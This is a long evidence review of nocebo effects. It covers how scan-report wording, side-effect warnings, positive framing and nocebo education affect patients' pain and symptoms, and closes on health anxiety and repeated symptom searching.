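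Most people would find the terms that radiologists often use for back scans worrying, and few know what they mean. Farmer, O'Connor and colleagues (2021), in *Consumer understanding of terms used in imaging reports*, asked 677 adults in five English-speaking countries about 14 of these terms, which usually describe nothing serious. The best understood was "disc degeneration", but only 35% of people thought they knew what it meant. Depending on the term, 59% to 71% would worry that they had a serious problem, 52% to 71% would worry that their pain would persist, and 42% to 57% would be afraid to move in case they did more damage. "Disc bulge" caused the most fear of moving.

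The researchers counted neutral answers as worry, so some of these people may have had no opinion. The survey also had no calmer wording for comparison. People who imagine any finding on a scan of their back might worry about it, whatever it is called.

### Experiments with imagined patients

O'Keeffe and colleagues made that comparison with 1,375 adults in Australia, Canada and Ireland. About a quarter had never had back pain. The rest had it at the time, and half of those had been treated for it at some point. Everyone read the same story, in which they saw a clinician about their back. Each person then received one of six diagnoses at random, with a short explanation. The clinician gave everyone the same reassurance that nothing serious seemed to be going on, the outlook was good and movement would help. People then answered questions on scales from 0 to 10.

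| Diagnosis | Need for a scan | Willingness to have surgery | Need for a second opinion | Seriousness | Expected recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis | 6.0 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| Degeneration | 5.7 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| Disc bulge | 5.7 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Non-specific low back pain | 4.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| Episode of back pain | 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
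| Lumbar sprain | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 |

The label "arthritis" raised the perceived need for a scan by 1.8 points compared with "episode of back pain" (d ≈ 0.6), even though both came with the same reassurance. The labels had the largest effect on people who were in pain and had previously sought treatment. Their perceived need for a scan was 6.6 after "degeneration" and 4.2 after "episode of back pain", compared with 4.9 and 4.0 among people who had never had back pain.

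The labels made almost no difference to whether people thought physical activity or work would harm their backs, except that people given the label "degeneration" agreed more that they should not do their normal work (3.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, against 2.6 to 2.9 for the other labels). This is evidence against the simplest version of the fear-avoidance account, in which a frightening diagnosis leads people to avoid activity. The clinician's remark about movement may have reassured people whatever their label. If so, telling people directly that moving is safe could protect them from some of the effects of an alarming label, but the experiment cannot test this because every group received the remark.

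The most reassuring label may not be the most accurate. People given the label "lumbar sprain" were the most optimistic about recovery, but the term implies an injury, and about a third of patients cannot recall anything that set off their pain. Guidelines recommend the term "non-specific low back pain", but many clinicians dislike it because they think patients will take it to mean that nobody knows what is wrong. The results slightly support this concern, since people given this label wanted a second opinion more than those given "lumbar sprain", though no more than those given "episode of back pain".

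Karran, Medalian and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of choosing words carefully*, tested whole scan reports in a similar way. They asked 660 adults to imagine that they had hurt their backs while lifting something and were recovering slowly. In one version, the doctor gave good information and ordered no scan. In the others, the doctor ordered a scan, and participants read either a standard report or one with less alarming terms in its summary, a note on how common the findings are in people without pain, or both. Participants then rated the state of their back, their worries about recovery and their plans to be active. The main outcome was the sum of these three ratings, with higher scores for more positive views.

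Scores rose by 0.9 points after a standard report, by 2.6 after a report with calmer terms, and by 3.0 when the doctor gave information without a scan. Good information had a small to medium benefit over a scan (d = 0.33 to 0.47), and people who imagined having no scan were also slightly more satisfied with their care. Some participants in the scan groups had learned beforehand what normal scans look like, but this made no difference.

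Even after reading the standard report, people on average felt a little better about their imaginary backs. The experiment therefore shows that some reports reassure more than others, but not that the usual ones do harm. About 80% of the participants had been to university, and the researchers recruited many of them through their own contacts. Neither experiment measured pain or followed people up after they had read the story and answered the questions, and someone who wants a scan at that moment might not arrange one.

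### Trials with real patients

*The catastrophization effects of an MRI report on the patient and surgeon* (Rajasekaran, Raja and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in India that randomised 44 people with back pain to two explanations of their MRI scans. One group of 21 got a full factual account of every abnormality. The other 23 learned which of their findings were normal for their age. After both groups had six weeks of treatment without surgery, average pain on a scale from 0 to 10 was 6.2 in the first group and 2.4 in the second, although they had started at similar levels. The first group also catastrophised more and had less confidence in their ability to do things despite the pain.

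The difference is an effect size of nearly 3, about twice the nocebo effect in the Essen experiment, where Kunkel and colleagues had repeatedly paired a red cross with painful heat. That would be a very large effect for the explanations alone to cause. Greco and Risso (2022), in *Algunos aspectos del informe de la resonancia magnética influirían en la percepción*, point out that the trial's report does not properly explain how the researchers assigned patients to groups or who knew which group a patient was in. If the staff knew, they might have treated the groups differently. Greco and Risso also argue that the factual explanation was gloomier than what patients hear in ordinary care, and they question whether giving it was ethical.

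The earlier trial by Ash and colleagues was much larger and found almost no effect. All 246 patients learned at the start that their condition was usually benign, and all had an MRI scan. Some patients and their doctors received the results within 48 hours. The others had to wait six months unless their symptoms became dangerous or the scan showed something urgent, as it did for one further patient, who had cancer. The doctors drew up each treatment plan before the scan, so the results could not influence it.

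After six weeks, 60% of the patients who knew their results had regained at least half of their lost function, compared with 67% of those who did not know them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pain was also similar in the two groups. The only reliable difference was in general health, one of eight health ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, it improved by 4.2 points among patients who knew their results and by 6.0 among those who did not, which is a small difference.

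Ash and colleagues compared knowing the scan results with not knowing them, while the Indian trial compared a worrying explanation with a comforting one. The patients in India had also had pain for at least 12 weeks, which gave them more time to develop frightening ideas about it. These differences could explain some of the gap between the trials' results. But given its size and missing details, the Indian trial needs repeating before anyone relies on its figures. For now, the better evidence is that learning about abnormalities on a scan has little effect on pain, at least when someone has already explained that back pain is usually harmless.

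Rewording a report could also affect patients through their doctors. In another part of the Indian study, 40 clinicians assessed 20 scans using both the routine and reworded reports. General orthopaedic surgeons, trainees and physiotherapists judged the same backs to be in better condition when they read the reworded reports, and chose less invasive treatment. The ten spine surgeons showed no significant difference.

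By far the largest trial tested whether a reassuring note changes patients' care. Jarvik, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Including Benchmark Prevalence Data of Common Imaging Findings*, enrolled 250,401 patients at 98 American clinics. Each clinic began, on a randomly chosen date, to receive spine reports with an added paragraph on how common various findings are in people of the same age without back pain. Over the following year, total spine care, including visits, scans, injections and operations, was 0.7% lower with the note, a difference well within the range of chance. The share of patients whose doctors prescribed opioids fell from 37.0% to 36.2%.

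This result is disappointing compared with the experiments with imagined patients, where people's wishes for scans and surgery changed easily. But the trial was a weaker test of wording because the note left the alarming terms in place. The researchers also took all their data from medical records, so they could not tell how many patients had read the note or whether those who did felt less pain.

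### What people hear before a needle goes in

Words have a clearer effect on pain when they come just before a painful procedure. In a 2010 trial, the anaesthetist Dirk Varelmann and colleagues randomised 140 women who were about to have an injection of local anaesthetic in the back before an epidural or spinal. Staff told half of them to expect a big bee sting and said that this was the worst part. They told the others that the anaesthetic would numb the area and keep them comfortable. Immediately afterwards, the women warned of a bee sting rated the pain of the injection at a median of 5 out of 10, and the others rated it at 3. The trial had no group that heard neither message, so some of the difference may be because the reassurance reduced pain rather than because the warning increased it.

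Colloca describes an older and smaller study of lumbar puncture, in which a doctor takes fluid from around the spinal cord through a needle. Seven of the 15 patients who were warned to expect a headache afterwards got one, compared with none of the 13 who were not warned. With so few people, the true difference could be much smaller, and the unwarned patients may also have been less likely to mention a mild headache.

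Emergency department staff may normally use harsher words with patients. *The Effect of Positive Therapeutic Communication on Pain (POPAIN) and Anxiety* sets out the plan for a trial with patients having blood taken from an artery. One group hears negative words, which the researchers chose because emergency staff use them most often. Another group hears reassuring phrases and then an unrelated question meant to distract them. The researchers adapted these phrases from an earlier trial, which found them beneficial when staff inserted a drip before surgery. Any benefit from the combination could come from the distraction as much as from the choice of words.

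In each case, someone in the room gave a warning about a specific pain that was about to happen. Someone who reads about a disc bulge at home is already in pain, and that pain will come and go for weeks. The bee-sting result is therefore good evidence that wording can change the pain people feel, but a poor guide to how much a written answer about backache would change it.

### Teaching people how pain works

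Telling people that nothing is wrong does not always reassure them. *'The MRI-scan says it is completely normal'* includes a transcript in which a clinician tells a patient with chronic pain that her scan was normal and asks whether she can live with the pain now that she knows this. She replies that she will still be worried, and she still has no explanation for the pain.

Pain neuroscience education tries to supply that explanation. As well as choosing calmer words, a clinician teaches the patient how nerves, the spinal cord and the brain produce pain, so that the patient finds pain less threatening and stops treating it as a measure of damage. In Traeger and colleagues' version, each patient had two one-hour sessions with diagrams, metaphors and stories. The clinicians addressed each patient's worries, such as a belief that permanent back damage kept them from working, and encouraged patients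 to stay active.

Pain education seems to help people with chronic back pain. *Multidisciplinary expert consensus on clinical diagnosis and therapies for low back pain* cites an analysis of 17 trials with 1,078 patients, in which adding pain education to exercise reduced pain by an extra 1.1 points on a 0 to 10 scale in the short term. The experts strongly recommend it for selected patients within a wider rehabilitation programme. Shin and Kim (2023), in *Carryover Effects of Pain Neuroscience Education*, pooled nine trials with 1,038 people and found a short-term reduction in pain of 1.55 standard deviations. That would be a very large effect, but the confidence interval is wide (0.50 to 2.59), so the average is a poor guide to what to expect in practice.

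Comparing exercise plus education with exercise alone has a weakness, because the patients who receive education also get hours of extra attention from somebody who takes their pain seriously, and they know they are getting something more. *Pain Neuroscience Education Reduces Pain and Improves Psychological Variables* compared a three-hour lecture with an educational booklet in 66 people with chronic pain. In both groups, pain fell (d = 0.70 after the lecture and 0.39 after the booklet) and knowledge about pain rose by almost the same amount. These are changes from before to after, so they include any improvement that would have happened without the lecture or the booklet.

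Traeger and colleagues controlled for the effect of attention by giving their comparison group a placebo version of the education. Clinicians spent two hours listening to these patients with interest, but gave them no information or advice. All 202 people in the trial had had back pain for less than six weeks and were at high risk of developing chronic pain. They all also got the standard advice to stay active from their usual doctors or physiotherapists.

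After three months, average pain had fallen from 6.3 to 2.1 in the education group and from 6.1 to 2.4 in the group that was only listened to. Pain was 0.3 points lower with education, with a confidence interval from 1.0 points lower to 0.3 points higher. Poor teaching is unlikely to explain this result, because Lorimer Moseley trained the clinicians. He co-wrote *Explain Pain*, the book on which the sessions were based, receives royalties from it, and is one of the trial's authors.

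A week after the sessions, patients who had received the education were less likely to think that pain was a sign of damage. They were also more confident that nothing serious was wrong, rating this 7.6 out of 10 compared with 6.5 in the other group. They catastrophised less too, but the researchers' analysis found that this had not reduced their pain. In acute back pain, this result contradicts the fear-avoidance model, which predicts that catastrophising less should reduce pain.

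Defenders of the model can reply that these patients had little room to improve, since most got better anyway, all had received sensible advice, and few were probably very frightened at the start. The model also concerns disability as much as pain, and patients who received the education were slightly less disabled at one week and three months. That difference was smaller than the amount that usually matters to patients, and it had gone by six months. Patients who received the education were also less likely to have sought care for their backs at three months (76% compared with 88%) or to have had a recurrence after a year (29% compared with 47%). However, the researchers tested many outcomes, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

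Two hours of teaching is also more than most clinics can offer. *Evaluating musculoskeletal imaging communication interventions using behavioural science*, a review of ways to explain scans to patients, found only one study that gave clinicians extra time for this. It gave them ten more minutes, and was too preliminary to show whether patients benefited. Chatbots don't have this time limit, but a long explanation on a screen may not work as well as a conversation with a trained clinician.

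### How much wording alone can do

Wording changes what people believe about their backs and what care they say they want, typically by one or two points out of ten when researchers ask them straight away. Researchers have found it much harder to show that wording changes the care people get. Two hours of education may have kept about one patient in eight from seeking care over three months, but a reassuring paragraph in a scan report made no measurable difference to the total amount of care people used.

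The effect of wording on pain depends a good deal on timing. During an injection, a few words can raise or lower pain scores by a couple of points. For back pain that lasts for weeks, the average effect is probably well under one point. Traeger and colleagues' trial makes a larger benefit unlikely in acute back pain, even from two hours of explanation, and replacing "degeneration" with "episode of back pain" in a single answer should do less. Chronic pain may be more responsive, but the trials suggesting this are weaker.

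A small average effect could still include serious harm to a few people. If an alarming diagnosis made one patient in ten worse by three points and had no effect on the rest, the average would rise by only 0.3. Traeger and colleagues designed their trial to detect a difference of one point, so it would probably have missed this. In the six-label experiment, the people who reacted most strongly to the labels were those who already had back pain and had sought treatment for it, which is some reason to look for such an effect.

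## Warnings about side effects and the duty to tell the truth

Researchers can isolate the effect of expectation better with medicines than with scan reports, because they can replace a drug with an identical-looking placebo. Some people who feel ill on a medicine feel about as ill on the placebo. This creates a problem for doctors, who have a duty to warn patients about side effects even though the warning may cause some of those effects.

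### A year of statins, placebos and empty bottles

The clearest evidence comes from the SAMSON trial, which Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021) report in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial of Statin, Placebo, and No Treatment*. They enrolled 60 people in Britain who had given up statins because of symptoms, mostly muscle aches, that began within two weeks of starting them. Each person got 12 bottles, one for each month, in random order. Four bottles contained atorvastatin, four contained placebo tablets and four were empty. Neither the participants nor the staff treating them knew which tablets were which. Participants rated their symptoms daily in a phone app from 0 (none) to 100 (the worst imaginable).

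The average score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 in placebo months and 16.3 in statin months. From these averages the researchers calculated a "nocebo ratio":

nocebo ratio = (placebo score − no-tablet score) ÷ (statin score − no-tablet score) = (15.4 − 8.0) ÷ (16.3 − 8.0) = 7.4 ÷ 8.3 ≈ 0.9

About 90% of the extra symptoms people had on statins also appeared when they took tablets without a statin. The remaining difference, 0.9 points out of 100, could easily be due to chance.

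The months with empty bottles allowed SAMSON to measure the nocebo effect rather than just the nocebo response. Without them, similar scores on statins and placebo might only mean that the participants ached all the time. *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* compares SAMSON with StatinWISE, a trial that randomised 200 patients but had no months without tablets. StatinWISE participants also had similar symptoms on statins and placebo, which is evidence against the statin being the cause but cannot show that taking tablets made anyone feel worse.

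Howard and colleagues planned to calculate a ratio for each person and average the results. This failed because some people had barely more symptoms on statins than on nothing, and others had fewer. For example, someone who scored 10 without tablets, 11 on statins and 15 on placebo would have a ratio of 5. The planned method gave an average of 2.2, with a confidence interval from −62.3 to 66.7, so an independent statistician advised them to pool the scores before calculating a ratio. Changing the main calculation after seeing the data is usually suspect, but here the three average scores support the same conclusion without any ratio.

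Symptoms on placebo were bad enough that participants stopped the tablets early in 38 of 221 placebo months, compared with 46 of 213 statin months. Participants also recovered just as fast after stopping placebo, with symptom scores falling by more than half within three days on 60% of occasions, compared with 50% for statins. Patients and doctors often test whether a drug is the cause by stopping it and seeing whether the symptoms clear up, but in SAMSON this test would have implicated the placebo too.

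The 90% figure does not apply to everyone who takes a statin, because all the participants had already felt ill on statins and had learned to expect trouble. The trial tested one dose of one statin and excluded people who had had dangerous side effects such as severe muscle breakdown. Participants also knew when their bottle was empty, and may have taken less notice of their aches in those months. SAMSON tested the effect of taking a tablet, not of reading a warning. Participants' expectations could have come from their own experience, friends, newspapers or leaflets, and the trial cannot separate these.

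### When the warning itself differed

An older trial of aspirin and sulfinpyrazone for unstable angina came closer to testing a warning, by accident. Because hospitals reviewed the trial separately, some patients signed consent forms that mentioned stomach side effects and others signed forms that did not. *Rapid overview of systematic reviews of nocebo effects* (Howick, Webster and colleagues, 2018) reports that mentioning these side effects led to a sixfold increase in the number of patients who withdrew because of minor stomach complaints. Ulcers and bleeding were about equally common with either form.

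The hospitals were not assigned at random, so they may have differed in other ways. The warning may also have made patients more likely to report an upset stomach, or to leave the trial because of one, without making their stomachs feel any worse. Still, a sixfold difference is large, and it arose in real patients deciding whether to continue a treatment.

*The “Are You OK?” Paradox*, a recent review of communication in health care, describes a consistent link between detailed warnings and more reported symptoms. There are exceptions. For example, an alarming briefing about acupuncture did not significantly increase complaints among people with chronic back pain. But in another experiment covered by *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions*, men with enlarged prostates were more likely to report reduced semen volume if they had heard about a drug's sexual side effects.

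### Side effects of vaccines that contained no vaccine

Much larger numbers come from trials of COVID-19 vaccines. *Frequency of Adverse Events in the Placebo Arms of COVID-19 Vaccine Trials* (Haas, Bender and colleagues, 2022) combined 12 trials with a total of 45,380 participants, about half of whom had received an inert injection such as salt water. The researchers compared how many people in the vaccine and placebo groups reported symptoms in the days after each dose, including systemic symptoms, which affect the whole body, such as headache and tiredness.

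| Symptoms | After placebo | After vaccine | Placebo rate as a share of vaccine rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic, first dose | 35.2% | 46.3% | 76% |
| Systemic, second dose | 31.8% | 61.4% | 52% |
| At the injection site, first dose | 16.2% | 66.7% | 24% |
| At the injection site, second dose | 11.8% | 72.8% | 16% |

Haas and colleagues conclude that nocebo responses accounted for 76% of systemic side effects after the first dose. The trials had no group without an injection, so expectation did not necessarily cause three-quarters of these side effects. If, to use an invented figure, 25% of people would have reported such a symptom without any injection, the nocebo effect would be about 10 people in 100, or 22% of the rate in the vaccine group. The true figure could be higher or lower than 25%. An injection can also make an arm sore regardless of what is in the syringe.

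The symptoms people reported after placebo were mostly vague, the kind that expectation or everyday life could cause. After the first placebo dose, 19% had a headache and 17% felt tired, but only 0.4% had a fever. After the second dose, 18% of vaccinated people had a fever, compared with 0.3% of those on placebo, so the vaccines themselves certainly caused some side effects.

Howick and colleagues searched 20 earlier reviews, covering 1,271 trials, for trials with an untreated group, and found only 15 with usable figures. Adverse events occurred in 6.5% of people on placebo and 4.25% of untreated people, so about two-thirds of the placebo group's adverse events would have happened anyway. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Nearly all of the 15 were acupuncture trials, and eight recorded no adverse events in either group. The researchers take the comparison as tentative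 evidence that adverse events on placebo are not all due to natural changes in symptoms, but SAMSON is much better evidence for this.

Another way to work around the missing group is to compare placebo patients across trials of different drugs. Tricyclics, an older type of antidepressant, are well known for causing a dry mouth. In figures collected by Howick and colleagues, 19.2% of placebo patients in tricyclic trials reported a dry mouth, compared with 6.4% in trials of newer antidepressants. Everyday causes of dry mouth should not produce a threefold difference between the two sets of trials, so the patients had probably picked up what to expect. Some of the gap may reflect how closely researchers asked about the symptom in each trial, since Colloca notes that more systematic questioning turned up more side effects.

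### Stating the same risk more gently

The simplest remedy is positive framing, which means telling people how many will not get a side effect instead of how many will. Faasse, Huynh and colleagues (2019), in *The Influence of Side Effect Information Framing on Nocebo Effects*, tested this on 112 healthy volunteers. Two groups took a sham capsule they believed was a benzodiazepine, a type of anti-anxiety drug. They learned about four possible side effects, framed positively for one group and negatively for the other. A third group took nothing.

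Both groups that took the capsule had more of the four symptoms than the group that took nothing, so positive framing did not prevent the nocebo effect, but it did reduce it at first. During the session, the average symptom score was 2.5 with positive framing and 3.9 with negative framing (d ≈ 0.5). By the next day this difference had disappeared, and people who had taken the capsule also had more symptoms that nobody had mentioned to them. The two framings had not led to reliably different expectations, so it is unclear how the wording affected symptoms.

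Webster, Weinman and Rubin (2018), in *Positively framed risk information in patient information leaflets reduces side effect reporting*, gave 203 volunteers a placebo and either a standard or a positively framed leaflet. An hour later, 54.5% of those with the standard leaflet blamed the tablet for at least one symptom, compared with 39.2% of those with the positive one. The number and severity of the symptoms blamed on the tablet did not differ significantly between the groups. The positive leaflet may therefore have changed what people blamed for their symptoms more than how they felt. It also did more than reframe the numbers, because it used "uncommon" for a side effect described as "common" in the standard leaflet.

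*Can Positive Framing Reduce Nocebo Side Effects?* (Barnes, Faasse and colleagues, 2019) reviewed six framing trials, only one of which involved patients. In that trial, 292 people with heart or lung disease had a flu vaccine. Those told how many people would not get each side effect reported fewer side effects three days later and missed less work, a longer-lasting benefit than Faasse and colleagues found. But in the reviewers' own trial, which used sham brain stimulation, telling people that 30% would not get a headache, rather than that 70% would, made no difference to headaches.

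More recent experiments are also discouraging. In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, Kube, Kelley and colleagues (2026) first asked 244 people to imagine taking various medicines. Negative framing made people expect more side effects from three of the four medicines. The researchers then put a dummy painkilling cream on the arms of 179 people and told them either that 25% of users get itching as a side effect or that 75% do not. Only 11% itched, and the framing made no difference. In a final experiment, the researchers told some people that 60% of users itch and said nothing about itching to others. Those who heard the warning thought itching much more likely but itched no more than the rest, so there was no nocebo effect that better wording could have reduced.

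Positive framing made side effects seem less likely in some experiments but not others, and it sometimes makes people feel slightly better for a while. It costs nothing and leaves out no information, so even a small benefit could justify it. The evidence that it reduces patients' symptoms for more than a day comes mainly from one vaccine trial.

### Teaching people about nocebo effects

Nocebo education tells people that expecting a side effect can help cause it. In two online experiments with 472 American adults, some watched a six-minute video about nocebo effects before imagining they had been prescribed a painkiller. The video reduced their general expectation of side effects, though it did not reliably reduce their expectation of any particular one, and made them more confident that they could control side effects. It also made them less interested in information about side effects.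 In the first experiment, they rated their intention to avoid reading or hearing about side effects at 54 out of 100, compared with 34 among people who had not seen the video.

Spotts, Coleman and Geers (2025), in *Comparing the effects of message framing and nocebo education on psychological outcomes*, tested both remedies on 210 adults who read about a treatment for COVID-19. Positive framing reduced worry and general expectations of side effects. Education made people feel better able to control and tolerate side effects, and again made them less inclined to look up more information about side effects. Unlike in the two earlier experiments, it did not reduce their general expectations. Nobody took a treatment in any of the three experiments, so none tested whether either remedy prevents symptoms.

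Trials that measured symptoms have had mixed results. *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which people with headaches took an inert tablet. Those who had learned about nocebo effects blamed fewer symptoms on it after two minutes, but not after four days. In a trial with chemotherapy patients, nocebo education made no difference after ten days, but by 12 weeks it had reduced symptoms by 4 points on a 70-point scale. About 30% of the patients had dropped out by then, and clinicians' ratings of side effects showed a different pattern.

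Patients may find their own data most convincing. After SAMSON, a doctor and a nurse went through each participant's scores with them. Six months later, 30 of the 60 were taking statins again, although all had joined the trial with no intention of restarting. There was no comparison group, however, and a year of practice with the tablets might have helped as much as the discussion. Of the 25 who had decided against restarting, 18 still gave side effects as the reason.

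### The argument for changing what patients hear

The case for telling patients about side effects differently can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. Telling people about possible side effects makes some of them feel ill who would otherwise have felt well.
2. Clinicians should avoid harming patients when they can do so without a greater cost to those patients.
3. Clinicians could reduce this harm by changing what they disclose, or how they word it, without a greater cost.
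4. They should therefore make those changes.

The evidence that warnings make people ill is good but uneven. The results from the consent forms in the angina trial and from the volunteers who took sham capsules support this claim, but those from the dummy cream clearly do not.

Few people would dispute that clinicians should avoid needless harm. They disagree about how to weigh the harm a warning can cause against the harm a patient can suffer from not hearing about a risk. In the angina trial, consent forms that left out stomach side effects spared patients some complaints, but ulcers and bleeding were just as common among those patients. A man who does not know that aspirin can make his stomach bleed may ignore black stools until he collapses. He has also lost the chance to decide that the risk isn't worth taking. The argument therefore supports rewording warnings much more strongly than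 leaving them out.

### Full lists, gentler wording, choice and silence

A full list of side effects hardly helps patients decide for themselves if they are too frightened or confused to use it, even though it seems to respect their autonomy by leaving nothing out. *Patient information leaflets* describes focus groups with 35 patients in Germany. The long lists of side effects and interactions in their leaflets had caused fear and led some back to their doctors for help. Shortening the lists might not solve the problem. Barnes and colleagues cite evidence that people remember warnings better, and have stronger nocebo effects, when a list is short.

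Full lists of side effects can also mislead. Halpern (2026), in *Why Patients Fear Statins Will Affect Their Memory*, cites a cardiologist who traces much of this fear to 2012, when American regulators added rare reports of memory loss to statin labels. Randomised trials have since found no such harm. Even for real side effects, leaflets usually give the share of users who get a symptom, not the share who get it because of the drug. After a first COVID-19 vaccination, 28.5% of people had a headache, but so did 19.3% after placebo, so the vaccine itself seems to have caused headaches in roughly 9 people in 100.

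*Nocebo effects of a simplified package leaflet compared to unstandardised oral information* describes an ibuprofen leaflet that gives this smaller number, which is less alarming than the usual figure and describes the drug's effect more accurately. It could still surprise patients, because their chance of having the headache is the same whatever causes it, so a good leaflet might give both numbers.

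Positive framing respects patients' autonomy because it keeps every risk and every number. It could give people a false sense of safety, but there is little evidence of this so far. In the flu vaccine trial, patients overestimated the risks under both framings, but less so with positive framing. In an online experiment with 1,067 people in England, readers found positively framed leaflets as credible as standard ones. They also judged the risks as accurately, provided the positive version said "9 in 10" rather than "90%".

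Clinicians could also let patients choose how much to hear. A doctor might explain that a drug has mild side effects that people notice more when they expect them, and ask whether the patient wants the details. Howick and colleagues mention a proposal to list rare harms on a web page for those who want to read about them. Rarity seems a poor way to decide what to put there, because a rare bleed matters more than a common headache. Patients should hear about any danger they could act on, even if they decline the other details.

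Letting patients decline warnings about side effects respects their autonomy only if they know roughly what they are declining. Nocebo education makes this harder to judge, because a video that informs people about nocebo effects also makes them want to hear less about side effects. A doctor who explains nocebo effects and then asks "Would you like the full list?" has already influenced the answer, which may be acceptable if the explanation is true and the patient can change their mind.

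Withholding information about side effects seems to work best but is the hardest approach to defend. *Influencing Side-Effects to Medicinal Treatments*, a review of brief psychological interventions, found the clearest reduction in side effects when researchers didn't mention them, but calls this ethically and legally problematic. Patients are also likely to find out what they weren't told. *Avoidance of nocebo effects by coincident naming of treatment benefits* reports this objection even to a milder approach, in which doctors adapt the information to each patient and withhold some of it. A patient who finds side effects in the leaflet that her doctor didn't mention has good reason to doubt the doctor's next reassurance, even if she badly needs it.

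*Explaining all without causing unnecessary harm* (Webster, Weinman and Rubin, 2019) says that British law requires clinicians to tell patients about every risk of a prescribed treatment. This overstates the duty a little. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the Supreme Court required doctors to take reasonable care that patients know of any material risk. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this patient would. The court accepted that patients may decline to hear about risks. It also allowed doctors to withhold information that would seriously damage a patient's health, but warned them not to abuse this exception. The chance of a mild nocebo headache would be far too minor to qualify. Framing risks positively and giving patients a genuine choice about hearing them are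 therefore fairly easy to reconcile with the ruling, but routinely withholding material risks is not.

### Whether positive framing is manipulation

Someone could object that a doctor who says "80% do not get a headache" chose the words for their effect on the patient, not for the information they convey. The patient doesn't know this and hasn't agreed to it. Most people would distrust the same wording from a drug company, which has an obvious interest in using it.

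The usual reply is that no wording is neutral. "20% get a headache" is a frame too, and it can make people expect more side effects. Kube and colleagues found that the format of the numbers also matters, since people expected more side effects after reading "1 in 100" than "1%". Because the doctor has to say something, choosing the less harmful of two accurate statements seems better than choosing the more harmful one out of habit.

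This reply is right, but it does not excuse every kind of positive wording. Calling a risk of 1 in 10 "uncommon" changes the meaning of the warning. So does telling patients that a side effect shows the drug is working, unless it does. In one of the trials Barnes and colleagues review, people who heard this message reported more side effects, though milder ones. A doctor could also say both that 20 people in 100 get a headache and that 80 do not. That would answer most of the objection, but the trials compared the positive wording with the negative wording, so nobody knows how much of the benefit would remain if patients heard both.

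A reasonable test of a doctor's wording is whether the doctor would be willing to explain it to the patient. Positive framing can pass this test, since a doctor could reasonably say, "I'm starting with the good number because worrying about headaches can bring them on." Explaining the framing might not weaken its effect either. Spotts and colleagues found no sign that positive framing worked less well on people who had just watched a video about nocebo effects. However, the video did not reveal that the researchers had framed the numbers, and an experiment with 210 people could have missed a modest reduction in the effect.

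## Health anxiety, repeated checking and reassurance

Patients usually hear a warning about side effects once or twice, but a person worried about a symptom can look it up twenty times in an evening. For some people, this checking causes more suffering than the symptom does. They may have health anxiety, a persistent worry about serious illness that is out of proportion to the medical evidence. Whether they check with a search engine, a blood pressure monitor, a relative or a chatbot, the worry tends to come back.

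### How the cycle works

Suppose a man feels his heart pounding after climbing stairs. He takes this as a sign of heart disease and looks it up. If the answer mentions heart attacks, he becomes more frightened. If he reads that a fast heartbeat is normal after exercise, he feels better for a while, then starts to wonder whether that applies to him. Either way, he is paying attention to his heart, so he notices beats he would normally miss. Fear also makes his heart beat faster, which gives him more sensations to explain, so he searches again.

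Fear can add new symptoms too. *Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026) describes a panic attack in which Pan, who has panic disorder, feared that his racing heart was a heart attack. Then his hands and feet went numb, and he began to fear a stroke. The numbness probably came from rapid breathing, which lowers the carbon dioxide in the blood, makes the blood more alkaline and causes tingling or numbness.

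This cycle may or may not include a nocebo effect. An alarming answer has caused one if it makes the man's chest feel tighter or sets off tingling in his hands, but not if it only keeps him awake worrying about the same flutter as before. A heartbeat he notices only because he is listening for it is harder to classify, since it may have been there all along. Most studies of health searching measure worry rather than symptoms, so they can't distinguish these cases. Worry is also a poor proxy for symptoms, since the warning in the Sydney nasal spray experiment increased students' pain without making them more anxious.

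### Cyberchondria

Cyberchondria, distressing health searching that people cannot stop, has no agreed definition, and no current classification of mental disorders recognises it (Vasiliu and Ciobanu, 2025, *Diagnosis and therapeutic challenges in the exploration of cyberchondria*). In practice, a person's questionnaire score determines how far they are considered to have it.

People with high cyberchondria scores also tend to have health anxiety. *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety* (Apostol, Trifu and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.63, so the two measures share about 40% of their variation (0.63² ≈ 0.4). The paper also reports that people with more severe cyberchondria see doctors and visit emergency departments more often, even after researchers control for health anxiety.

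Anxious people have more reason to search, so these findings don't show that searching makes people anxious. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) cites a study in which over half the users of symptom-checker apps scored above the clinical cutoff for health anxiety. The users of a tool that answers questions about symptoms may therefore be much more anxious than the general public, whether or not the tool adds to their anxiety.

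### Two experiments on web search that disagree

Experiments can separate the effect of searching from the anxiety people already had. In *Do Dr. Google and Health Apps Have (Comparable) Side Effects?*, researchers had 147 people, nearly all of them students, hyperventilate to bring on bodily symptoms. They then randomly assigned each person to Google the causes of the symptoms, enter them in a medical app, or wait. Google and the app were about equally upsetting. Both groups ended up in a worse mood than those who waited, with more health anxiety and a stronger feeling that they needed a doctor.

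Levine and Mehrotra (2021) found no such effect in a far larger group in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*. They gave each of 5,000 American adults one of 48 short descriptions of a health problem, ranging from a viral illness to a heart attack, and asked them to imagine it happening to a close family member. Participants rated how anxious they would be, searched the internet for about 12 minutes on average, and rated their anxiety again. Average anxiety was 3.3 out of 5 both times. Searching slightly improved their diagnoses, from 49.8% correct to 54.0%, and did not make them choose more urgent care.

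The most obvious difference is that the students had symptoms in their own bodies, while Levine and Mehrotra's participants read about a relative's imaginary symptoms. The participants seemed to take their cases seriously, since average anxiety before the search ranged from 2.6 for minor problems to 3.9 for emergencies. But they had no symptoms of their own to monitor, such as a pounding heart, so the part of the cycle that involves bodily sensations was missing.

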